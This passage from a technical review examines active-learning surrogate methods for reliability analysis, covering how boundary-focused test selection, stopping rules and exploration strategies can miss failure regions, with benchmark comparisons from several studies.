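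Like the guarantees for the ambiguity rule and randomised straddle, the theorem assumes that the true margin is a random draw from the engineer's Gaussian process and that the noise is normal with known size. It also requires continuous curves and a closed, bounded input space. Even under these assumptions, the method may fail on individual functions, as expected improvement does in optimization. The theorem shows only that such functions have zero probability under the model.

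The choice of loss also affects what the tests reveal. Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger proved a similar theorem for a criterion that minimises the variance of the failure probability, but it guarantees only that the probability will be right, not the boundary. In their counterexample, the margin is a straight line of unknown slope that passes through zero at the middle of the input range, so either the left half fails or the right half does. The failure probability is one half in both cases. Its variance is therefore already zero, and tests chosen by this criterion may never show which half fails.

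Consistency is also a limited guarantee. According to the same paper, any fixed design that eventually fills the whole space is consistent too, under very weak assumptions. The practical case for SUR is that it needs fewer tests, but the theorem doesn't show this because it gives no rate at which the loss falls.

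## How sampling near the estimated boundary can fail

Convergence theorems assume unlimited tests and a correct model, but an engineer has a few hundred tests at most and must estimate the model's settings from those same tests. Under these conditions, a boundary-focused criterion can miss a failure region entirely or put most of its tests on one stretch of the boundary. The model can also fit a smooth curve to an outcome that changes abruptly.

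### Failure regions that no test has hit

Suppose a failure region fills 2% of the input space. One uniformly random test misses it with probability 0.98, so a first batch of $n$ tests misses it with probability $0.98^n$. That is 0.82 for 10 tests, 0.36 for 50 and 0.05 for 150. For a given $n$, this probability depends on the region's share of the space, not on the number of inputs. If the region fills 0.1% of the space, it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

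Evenly spaced tests find a compact failure region more reliably than random tests do. With two inputs, a 9-by-9 grid always hits a circular region that fills 2% of the square, whereas 81 random tests miss it 19% of the time. But a straight strip of the same area can pass between the grid's rows. With six inputs, a grid needs 4,096 tests to guarantee hitting a ball that fills 2% of the space.

If the first batch misses the region, the chance that later tests find it depends largely on the estimated length scale. Suppose a radar fault makes the car crash at detection distances around 85 m, and the nearest tests, at 70 m and 100 m, returned margins of 25 m and 55 m. From these two tests, with $m$ and $s$ still at 20 m, the model predicts the following at 85 m:

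| Length scale | μ | σ | U | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 32.8 | 17.8 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| 30 m | 42.0 | 3.5 | 12.0 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

With the longer length scale, no boundary-focused criterion will choose 85 m while any doubt remains about the known boundary near 45 m. Unfortunately, the data support the longer length scale. The fault has not affected any of the margins measured so far, so they all lie on the straight line $d - 45$, and a long length scale makes such results more probable.

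*Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (2024) calls this "over-smoothing" and warns that it leads to too little exploration. Over-smoothing can also sustain itself. When the model has a long length scale, new tests go to the known boundary. If the margin varies smoothly there, the results support the long length scale. *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates* (2018) warns of such a feedback loop, in which sequential choices reinforce bad settings.

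The usual precaution is a larger, evenly spread first batch. According to *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011), researchers recommended this for expected improvement in 1998, after finding the method unreliable with few data points. *Distance-distributed design* instead proposes choosing the first batch for a good mix of distances between tests, because evenly spread tests have few close neighbours and so contain little information about how the margin varies over short distances. The mix makes the length scale easier to estimate. This helps when the margin is rough everywhere, but it wouldn't reveal a single narrow fault in an otherwise smooth margin.

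### Stopping too early

An engineer who has missed a region may also stop testing too soon. According to *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023), the usual rule for AK-MCS is to stop when the smallest $U$ among the candidates is at least 2. Under the model, each verdict then has at most a $\Phi(-2) = 0.023$ probability of being wrong. In the example with the 30 m length scale, the radar fault has a $U$ of 12, so it does not delay the stop.

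Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C2*, saw this happen on a modified Rastrigin function with two inputs and many separate failure regions. They compared the U-function with expected feasibility and with a new method based on conformal prediction, which calibrates prediction intervals against observed errors. Every method used the same 20 initial tests, 10,000 candidates and kind of Gaussian process. The table shows the median number of tests run when each method stopped and the median error in the failure probability over 50 runs.

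| Problem | True failure probability | U-function | Expected feasibility | Conformal (cautious version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin, 2 inputs | 0.073 | 409 tests, −25.7% | 564 tests, +0.7% | 541 tests, −0.3% |
| Four-branch system, 2 inputs | 0.0022 | 47 tests, −8.1% | 47 tests, −3.6% | 53 tests, −5.8% |
| Oscillator, 6 inputs | 0.039 | 118 tests, −1.7% | 32 tests, +5.5% | 105 tests, −1.5% |

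On the Rastrigin function, $\sigma$ became very small around the islands sampled with the U-function. $U$ then passed 2 everywhere, including on islands that no test had hit. For comparison, a plain Monte Carlo estimate from 409 random tests would have a standard error of about 18% and no bias towards underestimating the failure probability. Expected feasibility avoided the problem here but stopped too early on the oscillator, so changing the criterion does not always solve the problem.

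Moustapha and colleagues make the opposite criticism of the $U \ge 2$ rule, calling it extremely conservative and saying that it leads to unnecessary tests. Both criticisms are fair. The rule requires near-certainty about every candidate, which is excessive if the model is accurate, and it offers no protection against wrong predictions that have low estimated uncertainty.

The stopping threshold of $U = 2$ also has no fixed relation to the error in the failure probability. Suppose the engineer estimates that probability from 100,000 inputs, 100 of which the model predicts will fail. If $U$ were exactly 2 at every input, testing could stop with about 2,300 expected misclassifications, 23 times the number of predicted failures. Usually $U$ is far larger at most inputs, so the expected number of misclassifications is tiny long before $U$ reaches 2 at the last uncertain input. *REAK* (2020) points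 out that algorithms with the usual thresholds can therefore keep testing when the true error is already close to zero.

Several proposals tie the stop to the estimate itself. *Value of Information Analysis via Active Learning and Knowledge Sharing* (2020) describes a rule that ends testing when an estimated maximum relative error falls below a threshold. A simple version divides the expected number of wrong verdicts by the number of predicted failures, $N_f$:

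$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j} \Phi\big(-U(x_j)\big).$$

With 100 predicted failures and a threshold of 2%, the model may expect at most two wrong verdicts among all 100,000 inputs.

Another stopping rule uses the reliability index, $-\Phi^{-1}(P_f)$, which structural engineers often use to express failure probabilities. Moustapha and colleagues compute three values of the index, replacing the margin with $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$ in turn. They stop when the outer two values differ by at most 1% of the middle one, three times in a row. For a failure probability of 0.001, a 1% change in the index corresponds to a change of about 10% in the probability.

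A third approach is to check whether the estimate has stopped changing. Booth and Renganathan end the search for the boundary once two consecutive updates lie within the estimate's standard error, and then begin a second stage of testing. This avoids having to tune a threshold for each problem. Moustapha and colleagues warn that such stability rules can end the search too early if the first model is very inaccurate, and report that some teams require up to 10 stable rounds. However, an estimate that omits an undiscovered region can stay stable for any number of rounds.

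*An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) gives a stopping rule with a guarantee. It allows the verdict "too close to call" for margins within $\epsilon/2$ of zero. Each candidate's score is the smallest of three probabilities: that its margin is above zero, below zero, or outside this tolerance band. The score is the chance that the candidate's verdict is wrong. Testing stops when the scores sum to at most, say, 0.05. The chance of at least one wrong verdict cannot exceed that sum, so all the verdicts are right with probability at least 95%. With 10,000 candidates, the average score must fall to 0.000005, a far stricter threshold than 0.023. But the 95% is a probability under the Gaussian process, so a wrong length scale invalidates this guarantee too.

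### Checking the model against its own errors

The conformal method of Jaber and colleagues tries to correct for an overconfident model. For each completed test, it predicts the margin from all the other tests and compares the error with the standard deviation that the model gave:

$$R_i = \frac{|g(x_i) - \mu_{-i}(x_i)|}{\sigma_{-i}(x_i)}.$$

The subscript $-i$ means "without test $i$". The engineer can compute both quantities from the matrix $K^{-1}$ without refitting the model for each test. If the model is overconfident, many of these ratios are large, so the method widens its intervals at untested inputs. It then tests the input with the widest interval among those that contain zero. It stops when the failure probabilities computed from the two ends of the intervals differ by at most 0.001. This tolerance is loose for the four-branch system, whose failure probability is 0.0022.

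The theory behind the intervals assumes that the tests are interchangeable, like random draws, but adaptively chosen tests are not. With a target of 90%, the less cautious version's intervals contained the true margin at only 74% of inputs on a four-branch system. The cautious version's coverage was between 89% and 97% at the end of its runs. Jaber and colleagues could measure coverage only because their test functions are formulas that give the true margin at any input.

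The ratios are also limited because they come only from tested points. On the Rastrigin function, the known islands resemble the unknown ones, so the model's errors on the known islands are a fair guide to its errors on the others. But a lone radar fault in an otherwise linear margin would leave all the ratios small if no one had tested near it.

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured how missed failure regions affect the estimated failure probability. The test systems had four failure modes with known probabilities. Yeh counted a mode as unlearned if its estimated probability was wrong by more than a factor of two. At least one mode was unlearned in 198 of 1,660 runs, and all 198 underestimated the total failure probability. The estimates for the other modes were close to correct or slightly low, so they did not offset the shortfall.

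Of these runs, 181 used up their budget without meeting the stopping rule, which required $\hat\varepsilon \le 0.02$ twice in a row. The other 17 met it with estimates that were 11% to 62% too low. The rule ended 487 runs in total, so about 3.5% of the runs it ended had an unlearned mode. The error estimate and the failure probability come from the same surrogate, so a region that the surrogate confidently predicts is safe adds almost nothing to either.

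Yeh recommends checking how well the tests cover the space, or estimating each mode separately where the modes are known, but does not test how well these checks work. A simple independent check is to run extra random tests where the model predicts safety. A missed failure region that fills 2% of that area has only a 0.05 probability of escaping 150 such tests. Drawing the tests from the operational distribution gives the same assurance about how often the region would be encountered in use, rather than about its area. For failures as rare as one in 100,000, this check needs about as many tests as the Monte Carlo simulation that the surrogate was meant to replace.

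### Tests that pile up on one stretch of boundary

A criterion can also find the right boundary and then keep sampling one part of it. The U-function can do this because it gives every point on the predicted boundary the same score. Measurement noise makes the problem worse. Ishibashi and colleagues explain that if an input's true margin is almost zero, its verdict stays near fifty-fifty even after many tests, so a rule based on misclassification probability keeps selecting it. The "too close to call" verdict avoids this, because an input near zero gets a low score once it has been well tested.

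Weighting the score by the operational density can make tests pile up even without noise. Yeh used such a weighted score on a 23-bar truss with ten random inputs, a failure probability of about 0.0015 and apparently a single most probable failure point. Three numerical search methods that usually found the maximum of the score placed their tests very close to that point. After 200 tests, their median estimates were 31%, 73% and 92% of the true failure probability. AK-MCS, which picks the smallest $U$ from a random list, spread its tests along the boundary and had a median of 101%. Maximising the score more successfully therefore made the estimate worse, because the model continued to classify failures elsewhere as safe. Yeh noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and the follow-up analyses support this explanation but do not isolate the density weight as the cause.

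Betti and colleagues studied pile-ups in more detail, with a support vector machine in place of a Gaussian process. This model uses only pass-or-fail results. It fits a function

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the verdict of test $i$, and $K$ is a squared exponential kernel. The sign of $f$ gives the predicted verdict, and $f = 0$ is the estimated boundary. The fit separates the two verdicts as widely as it can, and most of the weights $a_i$ come out as zero, so only tests near the boundary affect its shape.

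The standard way to choose tests for this model is margin sampling, which picks the candidates with the smallest $|f|$. (The name does not refer to the safety margin $g$.) The rule does not use $\sigma$, so it does not favour regions with few tests. Teams usually run several tests at once, and the candidates with the smallest $|f|$ may all be close together.

Betti and colleagues tried margin sampling on three wavy boundaries in a square with sides of length 2. The waves become shorter from one boundary to the next, and the sharpest bends on the second and third are roughly 4 and 12 times as tight as on the first. Each run started with 10 tests and continued to 100 on the first boundary and 150 on the others, with 200 random starts for every method. They also tested cluster sampling, which groups the candidates near the boundary and tests the centre of each group. Their "random" baseline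 chose evenly spread points without using the test results.

They scored the final boundaries in two ways. The F1 score compares verdicts. If $TP$ is the number of inputs correctly labelled positive (here, failing), $FP$ the number wrongly labelled positive and $FN$ the number wrongly labelled negative, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The Hausdorff distance between the two boundaries is the largest distance from a point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other.

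On the first boundary, every adaptive method reached a high F1 score, although margin sampling was slower at the start. On the two more curved boundaries, margin and cluster sampling had a larger Hausdorff distance than random sampling. They refined some stretches of the boundary and missed others entirely.

### Why the F1 score hid the missing stretches

The third boundary is the curve $x_2 = 0.05 + x_1 + 0.3\sin(4\pi x_1)$. Suppose inputs above it fail, and an estimated boundary follows it exactly except at one trough, where it cuts straight across. The area between the two curves is about 0.05, out of a failing area of about 1.9. The F1 score is 0.99, but the Hausdorff distance is about 0.22, more than a tenth of the side of the square. The misclassified inputs are all failures in that trough, which the model classifies as safe.

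F1 adds up errors over the whole area, so a local error hardly changes it. Betti and colleagues call it "somewhat deceiving" on this boundary, where cluster sampling had the best early F1 score among the adaptive methods but a poor Hausdorff distance throughout. However, one tiny false island far from the true boundary can make the Hausdorff distance very large. Computing this distance also requires knowing the true boundary, and even with a formula for the boundary, Betti and colleagues could compute it reliably only for up to four inputs. Neither measure depends on how often each input occurs in use.

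### Moving along the boundary

Their remedy has two parts. One generates many candidates along the whole estimated boundary, and the other picks a well-separated batch from them.

To generate candidates, they use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that imitates a frictionless ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is

$$E(x) = \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2,$$

so the estimated boundary is the floor of a valley. The slope pushes the ball back towards the floor whenever it strays, but no force opposes its motion along the valley. One push can therefore carry it a long way along the boundary. The constant $\lambda$ sets how steep the sides are. Betti and colleagues used 50, which keeps most candidates where $|f|$ is below about 0.14, and found that values from 10 to 100 worked about equally well.

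Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the support vector machine to all the results.
2. Start ten balls near the estimated boundary, give them random pushes and record 200 positions from each.
3. From these 2,000 candidates, repeatedly pick one that is far from the tests already chosen, until the batch is full.
4. Run the batch and start again.

The rolling uses only the formula for $f$ and its slope, so it requires no simulations. In a timing test with up to ten inputs, generating candidates for a whole run of 200 tests took about a minute.

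To find out which part of their method mattered, Betti and colleagues also combined margin sampling with the space-filling selection. On the simplest boundary, this combination did about as well as the full method, so the selection accounted for most of the gain. On the second boundary, the full method was better on both measures, especially Hausdorff distance. The full method also gained an advantage as the number of inputs grew. From four inputs upward, the combination became unstable because, with a fixed list of 2,000 candidates, few fall near the boundary in a larger space. Replacing the rolling ball with a sampler that moves in small random steps also gave worse results, because the sampler spread too slowly along the valley.

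On the most curved boundary, the random baseline outperformed adaptive testing on both measures in the early rounds, when the estimated boundary was still too inaccurate to guide the choice of tests. Betti and colleagues suggest a larger first batch when engineers expect such a complicated boundary.

Spreading tests along the estimated boundary does not help find a region that the model missed. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that their method refines a boundary the first batch already found, and that there is no clear reason it would discover a separate one.

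### Outcomes that jump

The model can also be wrong about the shape of the outcome. Suppose the radar either tracks the obstacle or loses it, so the margin jumps from −10 m to 30 m at some distance between 40 m and 60 m. There is a failure boundary, but the margin is not zero at any distance, so the boundary is not a level set of $g$.

The size of the margin is now misleading. A straight line between the two results crosses zero a quarter of the way along, at 45 m, only because −10 is closer to zero than 30 is. If the jump is near 60 m, each test at the predicted crossing removes only a quarter of the remaining interval, so narrowing 20 m to less than 1 m takes 11 tests. Bisection ignores the size of the margin and needs five. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel can similarly misplace the boundary because it models the jump as a slope.

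Betti and colleagues compared the two approaches on three simulators with jumps or very steep changes. They fitted Gaussian processes to the outputs, using a Matérn kernel whose roughness and length scales they re-tuned after every batch, and chose tests by straddle or variance sampling. They also ran support vector machines trained only on which side of the threshold each result fell.

| Simulator | Inputs | Total tests | Random starts | Gaussian process | Support vector machine |
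|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling between two hollows | 3 | 250 | 200 | straddle never reached an F1 of 0.97 | some runs reached 0.97 |
| Genetic switch with two stable states | 4 | 250 | 200 | never reached 0.95 | some runs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 0.99 |
| Water flow after a dam break | 4 | 200 | 50 | struggled to reach acceptable accuracy | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed the fewest tests |

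The first simulator takes a ball's launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls, and outputs the ball's final position, which is in one of two hollows. Straddle did well with few tests but fell behind when the target was a high score. If half the inputs fail and errors are equally common on both sides, an F1 of 0.95 means that 5% of verdicts are wrong. So on the genetic switch, the Gaussian processes did not get below roughly that error rate in any of the 200 runs.

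Because the comparison is between whole methods, it does not show that straddle itself is at fault. A Gaussian process that models pass or fail through a hidden score would also avoid fitting the jump, but Betti and colleagues did not include one. They also reported only F1 for these simulators, and F1 did not reveal missing stretches on the wavy boundaries.

Betti and colleagues say that regression on the margin would have solved their wavy examples more efficiently, because those outcomes are smooth. Engineers who need both the margin and the pass/fail result can separate the regions with a classifier and then fit a surrogate within each. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018) did this for models of the heart's electrical activity. Its adaptively chosen tests reduced the error in the fitted surface faster than random ones, although the improvement slowed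 after about 400 adaptive tests.

A classifier also needs labels, and a jump does not always coincide with a known threshold. *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations* (2014) assigns each new result to a side of the jump by comparing it with nearby results that already have labels. This works only where the output varies less within each side than across the jump. If the margin varies by 50 m on the safe side and the jump is only 40 m, comparing a new test with distant results can give it the wrong label, so the comparison has to use only nearby ones.

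## Ways to balance exploration and boundary refinement

Every pointwise criterion builds in a trade-off between closeness to the predicted boundary and uncertainty, and the earlier examples show how much that trade-off can matter. Moran and Morato instead treat the choice of a test as a problem with two separate objectives, a small $|\mu|$ for boundary refinement and a large $\sigma$ for exploration. Engineers can then set the balance explicitly and change it during a run.

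### The Pareto front

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Candidates A, B and C from the earlier example, with $|\mu|$ of 0.02, 1.0 and 3.0 m and $\sigma$ of 0.05, 0.8 and 1.5 m, are all on the front, because each is more uncertain than the one before it but farther from the predicted boundary. A candidate with $|\mu|$ = 1.5 m and $\sigma$ = 0.7 m would not be on the front, because B is closer to the predicted boundary and more uncertain. In Moran and Morato's experiments, the front often contained fewer than 2,000 of a million candidates.

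Any criterion that strictly improves with both objectives picks a candidate on the front. To prove this, write the score as $\varphi(-|\mu|, \sigma)$, with $\varphi$ strictly increasing in both arguments. Let $x^*$ have the highest score, and suppose that some $x$ dominates it. Then

$$\varphi(-|\mu(x)|, \sigma(x)) \ge \varphi(-|\mu(x^*)|, \sigma(x)) \ge \varphi(-|\mu(x^*)|, \sigma(x^*)).$$

The first inequality holds because $x$ is at least as close to the boundary as $x^*$, and the second because it is at least as uncertain. One of them is strict, so $x$ scores higher than $x^*$, which is a contradiction.

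The proof covers straddle and expected feasibility. It also covers the U-function, except on the predicted boundary, where all points get the same score. The U-function can therefore pick a boundary point even when a more uncertain boundary point dominates it.

A candidate can be on the front without balancing exploration and boundary refinement. Ties aside, the front includes the candidate with the largest $\sigma$, however far it is from the predicted boundary, and the candidate closest to that boundary, however small its $\sigma$.

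Multiplying a score by the operational density can select a test that is off the Pareto front. Suppose a tester has tested the brake at 20 m/s with detection distances of 40 m and 60 m, and can now choose only between 50 m and 66 m. At 50 m, $|\mu|$ is 4.0 and $\sigma$ is 11.9. At 66 m, $|\mu|$ is 17.8 and $\sigma$ is 10.9, which is worse on both objectives. The score $2\sigma - |\mu|$ is 19.8 at 50 m and 4.0 at 66 m. But cars meet distances around 66 m about 18 times as often as distances around 50 m, so multiplying by the density makes 66 m score higher.

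That may be justified, because a wrong verdict at 66 m also distorts the failure probability 18 times as much, and neither objective takes this into account.

### A fixed balance, a schedule and a feedback rule

To choose a candidate from the front, Moran and Morato first rescale each objective so that its worst value on the front is 0 and its best is 1. If $r$ is the rescaled closeness and $e$ is the rescaled uncertainty, A has $(r,e)$ = (1, 0), B has (0.67, 0.52) and C has (0, 1). An ideal candidate would have (1, 1).

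The compromise rule picks the candidate nearest to this ideal point, which is B at a distance of 0.58, compared with 1 for both A and C. The knee rule draws a straight line between the two ends of the front and picks the candidate furthest from that line on the side nearer the ideal point, which is also B.

The compromise rule can choose tests that straddle would never choose, whatever the value of straddle's constant $\kappa$. If B's $\sigma$ were 0.5 m, the straddle score $\kappa\sigma - |\mu|$ would select A for $\kappa$ below about 2.06 and C above it, but never B. The compromise rule would still pick B. Its weakness is that its rescaling depends on which other candidates are in the set. Adding a remote candidate with $|\mu|$ = 30 m and $\sigma$ = 5 m makes the compromise rule switch from B to C, although B and C are unchanged. With straddle or the U-function, a new candidate can win,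 but it can't change the order of the others.

The remaining rules vary the balance with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and pick the candidate with the smallest

$$s = \sqrt{(1-\gamma)(1-r)^2 + \gamma(1-e)^2}.$$

The rule uses only uncertainty when $\gamma = 1$ and only closeness when $\gamma = 0$. In the example, it picks A for $\gamma$ below 0.12, B for $\gamma$ between 0.12 and 0.79, and C for $\gamma$ above 0.79.

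The linear schedule lowers $\gamma$ from 1 to 0 in equal steps over the first 50 chosen tests and then leaves it at 0. If A, B and C were the candidates every time, it would pick C for about the first 10 tests, B until about the 43rd and A after that. The schedule explores first because a tester has to find the failure regions before refining their edges. But 50 is arbitrary, and a hard problem may need more exploration.

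The feedback rule tries to work out from the results when to switch. Let $\Delta$ be the average relative change in the estimated failure probability over the last two steps. The rule sets

$$\gamma = \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\Delta - \Delta_0)}}, \qquad \lambda = 40, \quad \Delta_0 = 0.2.$$

This is a steep logistic curve. With $\gamma_{\max} = 1$, the weight is 0.98 when the estimate has been changing by 30% per test, 0.5 at 20% and 0.02 at 10%. In the example, the rule would pick C for changes above 23% and A for changes below 15%, so in practice it works much like a switch.

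An estimate that keeps changing sharply is a fair sign that the model's predictions don't yet locate the failures reliably. A steady estimate is weaker evidence that they do, since it may omit an undiscovered failure region. In that case, the feedback rule shifts to refinement when exploration is most needed. The relative change in the estimate is also undefined while the model predicts no failures.

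### Portfolios and random choice

A portfolio keeps several criteria and draws one at random before each test. The version in Moran and Morato's benchmark, which Hong and colleagues published in 2023, has five members. Two are the U-function and expected feasibility. The third, the expected risk function, is the average amount by which the true margin falls on the wrong side of zero,

$$\sigma\,\phi(U) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-U),$$

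which is the expected loss in the proof for randomised straddle. The fourth, REIF (the reliability-based expected improvement function), is $2\sigma - |\mu|$ in the form that Moran and Morato use, so it is practically the straddle score with 2 in place of 1.96. The fifth, REIF2, is REIF multiplied by the operational density.

At each step, every member proposes a test and receives the reward $-|\mu|$ for its own proposal. The portfolio adds up each member's rewards, discounting older ones by a factor of 0.7 per step, and rescales the totals to values $q_i$ between 0 and 1. It then uses member $i$'s proposal with probability

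$$p_i = \frac{e^{2q_i}}{\sum_j e^{2q_j}}.$$

The best-rewarded member is therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to be drawn as the worst-rewarded one, and its probability never exceeds 65%. The reward measures how close a proposal is to the predicted boundary rather than how much the test improved the model, so it consistently favours refinement. Most of the exploration comes from the random draw.

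The test itself can also be chosen at random. *Rare Event Detection by Acquisition-Guided Sampling* (Liao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) does this using a probability density that increases with the acquisition score. If the expected feasibility scores of A, B and C were used directly as weights, A would have a 5% chance of being chosen, B 50% and C 46%. In a continuous input space, the chance of testing a region depends on its area as well as its scores, so a broad region of moderate scores can receive more tests than a narrow peak.

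Liao and colleagues aimed to find as many separate failure regions as possible, not to map their edges. On a two-input function with three such regions, repeatedly choosing the input with the highest score usually found one region and then no others, while choosing inputs at random based on the same scores kept finding more. When they moved the threshold to make the regions smaller, random draws based on a confidence bound found an average of 2.5 of the three regions within 80 evaluations, and 1.9 when the regions were smaller still, with 30 runs per average.

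These scores came from Bayesian optimization and reward extreme outcomes, so maximising them leads to the single worst region. Straddle isn't designed to look for the worst outcome, so the experiments don't show that random draws would beat it. However, Liao and colleagues found that with little data the scores can be so similar everywhere that the random draws are almost uniform. They designed a sharper score to fix this, the model's predicted chance of failure divided by its predicted chance of a pass. It found a first region faster, but the search could get stuck there.

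### Separate criteria for the whole space and for small regions

With dozens of inputs, $\sigma$ is large almost everywhere, the straddle score is nearly constant and straddle behaves much like random sampling. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, respond by splitting the two jobs between two straddle scores. Their method, TRLSE, maintains a set of boxes called trust regions, usually about 50, and fits a separate Gaussian process to the tests in and just around each one. A global Gaussian process covers the whole space. Each round has four steps:

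1. Move every box so that its centre is the point inside it whose predicted margin is closest to zero.
2. Enlarge the boxes that straddle the predicted boundary and shrink the others.
3. Replace any box that has shrunk below half its initial volume. The new box is centred on the point outside all boxes with the highest straddle score under the global model, and the tester runs a test there.
4. Run the test with the highest straddle score under the local models, in whichever box it lies.

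For step 2, let $l$ and $h$ be the lowest and highest ends of the local model's 95% intervals anywhere in the box. The method multiplies the volume by

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{8P-6}}, \qquad P = \Phi\left(1.96\,\frac{|l+h|}{h-l}\right).$$

A box grows by a factor of 1.76 if its margins could range from −20 to 20 m, shrinks to two thirds of its volume if they could range from −10 to 30 m, and shrinks to 28% if they could range from 0 to 40 m. A box that no longer contains the boundary therefore disappears within a few rounds, and the search continues in a new box elsewhere.

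Ngo and colleagues proved that for each point outside the boxes, with probability at least 97.5%, the verdict is right unless the true margin is within a tolerance of zero. The tolerance shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of boxes started so far and $\gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ measurements could provide. The theorem does not cover points inside the boxes, which may occupy a tiny share of the space but are where the method predicts the boundary to be.

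TRLSE was compared with random tests, plain straddle and a neural-network method on eight problems with 10 to 1,000 inputs, with ten runs each. It had the best final F1 score on five problems and tied with the neural-network method on another. On problems with very many inputs, TRLSE did much worse when new boxes started at random places instead of places chosen with the global straddle score.

The exceptions matter for safety testing. Plain straddle had the best F1 score, averaged over the run, on a vehicle design problem with 124 input variables, where only 3.3% of inputs lay above the threshold. On the other seven problems, at least 20% did. High scores are also harder to reach with 1,000 input variables. On one such problem, TRLSE finished with an F1 of about 0.42, compared with 0.33 for labelling every input as above the threshold, and plain straddle found almost none of the inputs above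 it. TRLSE took 4 minutes to run on the smallest problem and about 7.5 hours on the largest ones, where straddle took under 10 minutes.

### Eleven strategies on six test functions

Moran and Morato compared the knee rule, the compromise rule, the linear schedule and the feedback rule with the portfolio, its five members and a look-ahead criterion called expected integrated error reduction. They ran each strategy with the same 15 random seeds, each giving a different set of initial tests. They allowed 200 tests for functions with two inputs and 500 for the others. A run met the target when its relative error in the failure probability stayed below a set level for several steps in a row.

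| Function | Inputs | Failure probability | Target error | Sampling error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch, first version | 2 | 0.0045 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| Four-branch, second version | 2 | 0.0022 | 0.2% | 0.67% |
| Hat | 2 | 0.00039 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Himmelblau | 2 | 0.00017 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 6 | 0.029 | 0.05% | 0.18% |
| Two-degree-of-freedom oscillator | 8 | 0.0048 | 10% | 0.46% |

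The last column gives the sampling error of each estimate, calculated from the Monte Carlo formula for ten million surrogate predictions. These errors are negligible for most purposes, but they exceed the target on five of the six functions. On the first function, even a perfect surrogate would miss the target with about five out of six samples of ten million points.

This may be because Moran and Morato set each target at the lowest median error that the fifth-best pointwise strategy reached at any step. Choosing the lowest error favours a step where the sampling errors happened to be small. The ranking is still informative, because a strategy that becomes accurate early has more chances to meet the target, but the counts below are not the number of tests a team would need for 0.1% accuracy.

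The table shows the mean number of tests to reach the target. To compute the average rank, Moran and Morato ranked all 165 runs on each function from fastest to slowest and averaged each strategy's ranks over the six functions, so the middle rank is 83.

| Strategy | Average rank | Four-branch, first | Four-branch, second | Hat | Himmelblau | Nonlinear oscillator | Two-degree oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
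| Portfolio | 61.2 | 149 | 133 | 151 | 141 | 198 | 223 |
| Linear schedule | 63.2 | 177 | 154 | 133 | 146 | 248 | 141 |
| Expected integrated error reduction | 65.1 | 174 | 158 | 123 | 156 | 271 | 151 |
| Feedback rule | 68.4 | 179 | 168 | 159 | 133 | 253 | 158 |
| REIF | 69.1 | 146 | 157 | 145 | 159 | 238 | 290 |
| Expected risk | 71.1 | 155 | 140 | 128 | 175 | 281 | 362 |
| Expected feasibility | 78.7 | 163 | 174 | 129 | 162 | 340 | 318 |
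| Knee rule | 79.2 | 159 | 159 | 163 | 143 | 321 | 366 |
| REIF2 | 82.7 | 174 | 196 | 148 | 160 | 265 | 264 |
| U-function | 85.9 | 199 | 200 | 134 | 152 | 261 | 138 |
| Compromise rule | 95.4 | 186 | 189 | 161 | 147 | 362 | 447 |

Runs that missed the target count as 201 or 501 tests, one more than the budget. This makes the means too low by an unknown amount wherever runs missed, since a run with a budget of 200 counts as 201 whether it would have needed 210 tests or 2,000. On the first four-branch function, the linear schedule, expected integrated error reduction and the feedback rule each had a median of 201, so at least half their runs missed. Moran and Morato describe their adaptive strategies as "consistently meeting strict error targets", but even the linear schedule, which missed least often, did so in 20 of 105 runs, counting those on a seventh function with 40 inputs. The portfolio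 missed in 25.

The U-function nearly always exhausted its budget on the four-branch functions, yet had the lowest mean on the two-degree-of-freedom oscillator. To explain such reversals, Moran and Morato calculated the weight $\gamma$ that would have led to each test a strategy chose. For the U-function, the weight stayed close to 0 throughout, which is almost pure refinement. On the four-branch function, whose failures lie in four directions, the U-function apparently got trapped in some of the failure regions. The error curves, which don't depend on the strict target, support this explanation, since the U-function often needed nearly twice as many tests as the others to reach a similar error.

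The same tendency helped on the nonlinear oscillator, where exploration mostly wasted tests. The compromise rule kept $\gamma$ near 0.5 throughout and was among the slowest on both oscillators. The linear schedule's error on the nonlinear oscillator dropped as soon as it switched to refinement. With expected feasibility, $\gamma$ started near 0.5 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 after about 25 tests. This worked well on the four-branch functions but was slow on the oscillators.

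The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on which functions are in the benchmark, and two of the six are versions of the four-branch function. Without those two, the linear schedule has the best average rank, followed by expected integrated error reduction and the feedback rule. The U-function rises from tenth to fourth, and the portfolio falls from first to fifth. On this evidence, a team has little reason to avoid the U-function if it knows its system has one main way of failing.

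Expected integrated error reduction came third overall, but a run of 200 tests took about 3 hours, compared with 25 to 30 minutes for the pointwise criteria and 30 to 40 minutes for the four rules that choose from the front. To limit computing time, Moran and Morato used it to score only the 500 candidates with the smallest $U$. The criterion still did far better than the U-function on the four-branch functions, so the shortlist contained useful tests that the U-function ranked too low.

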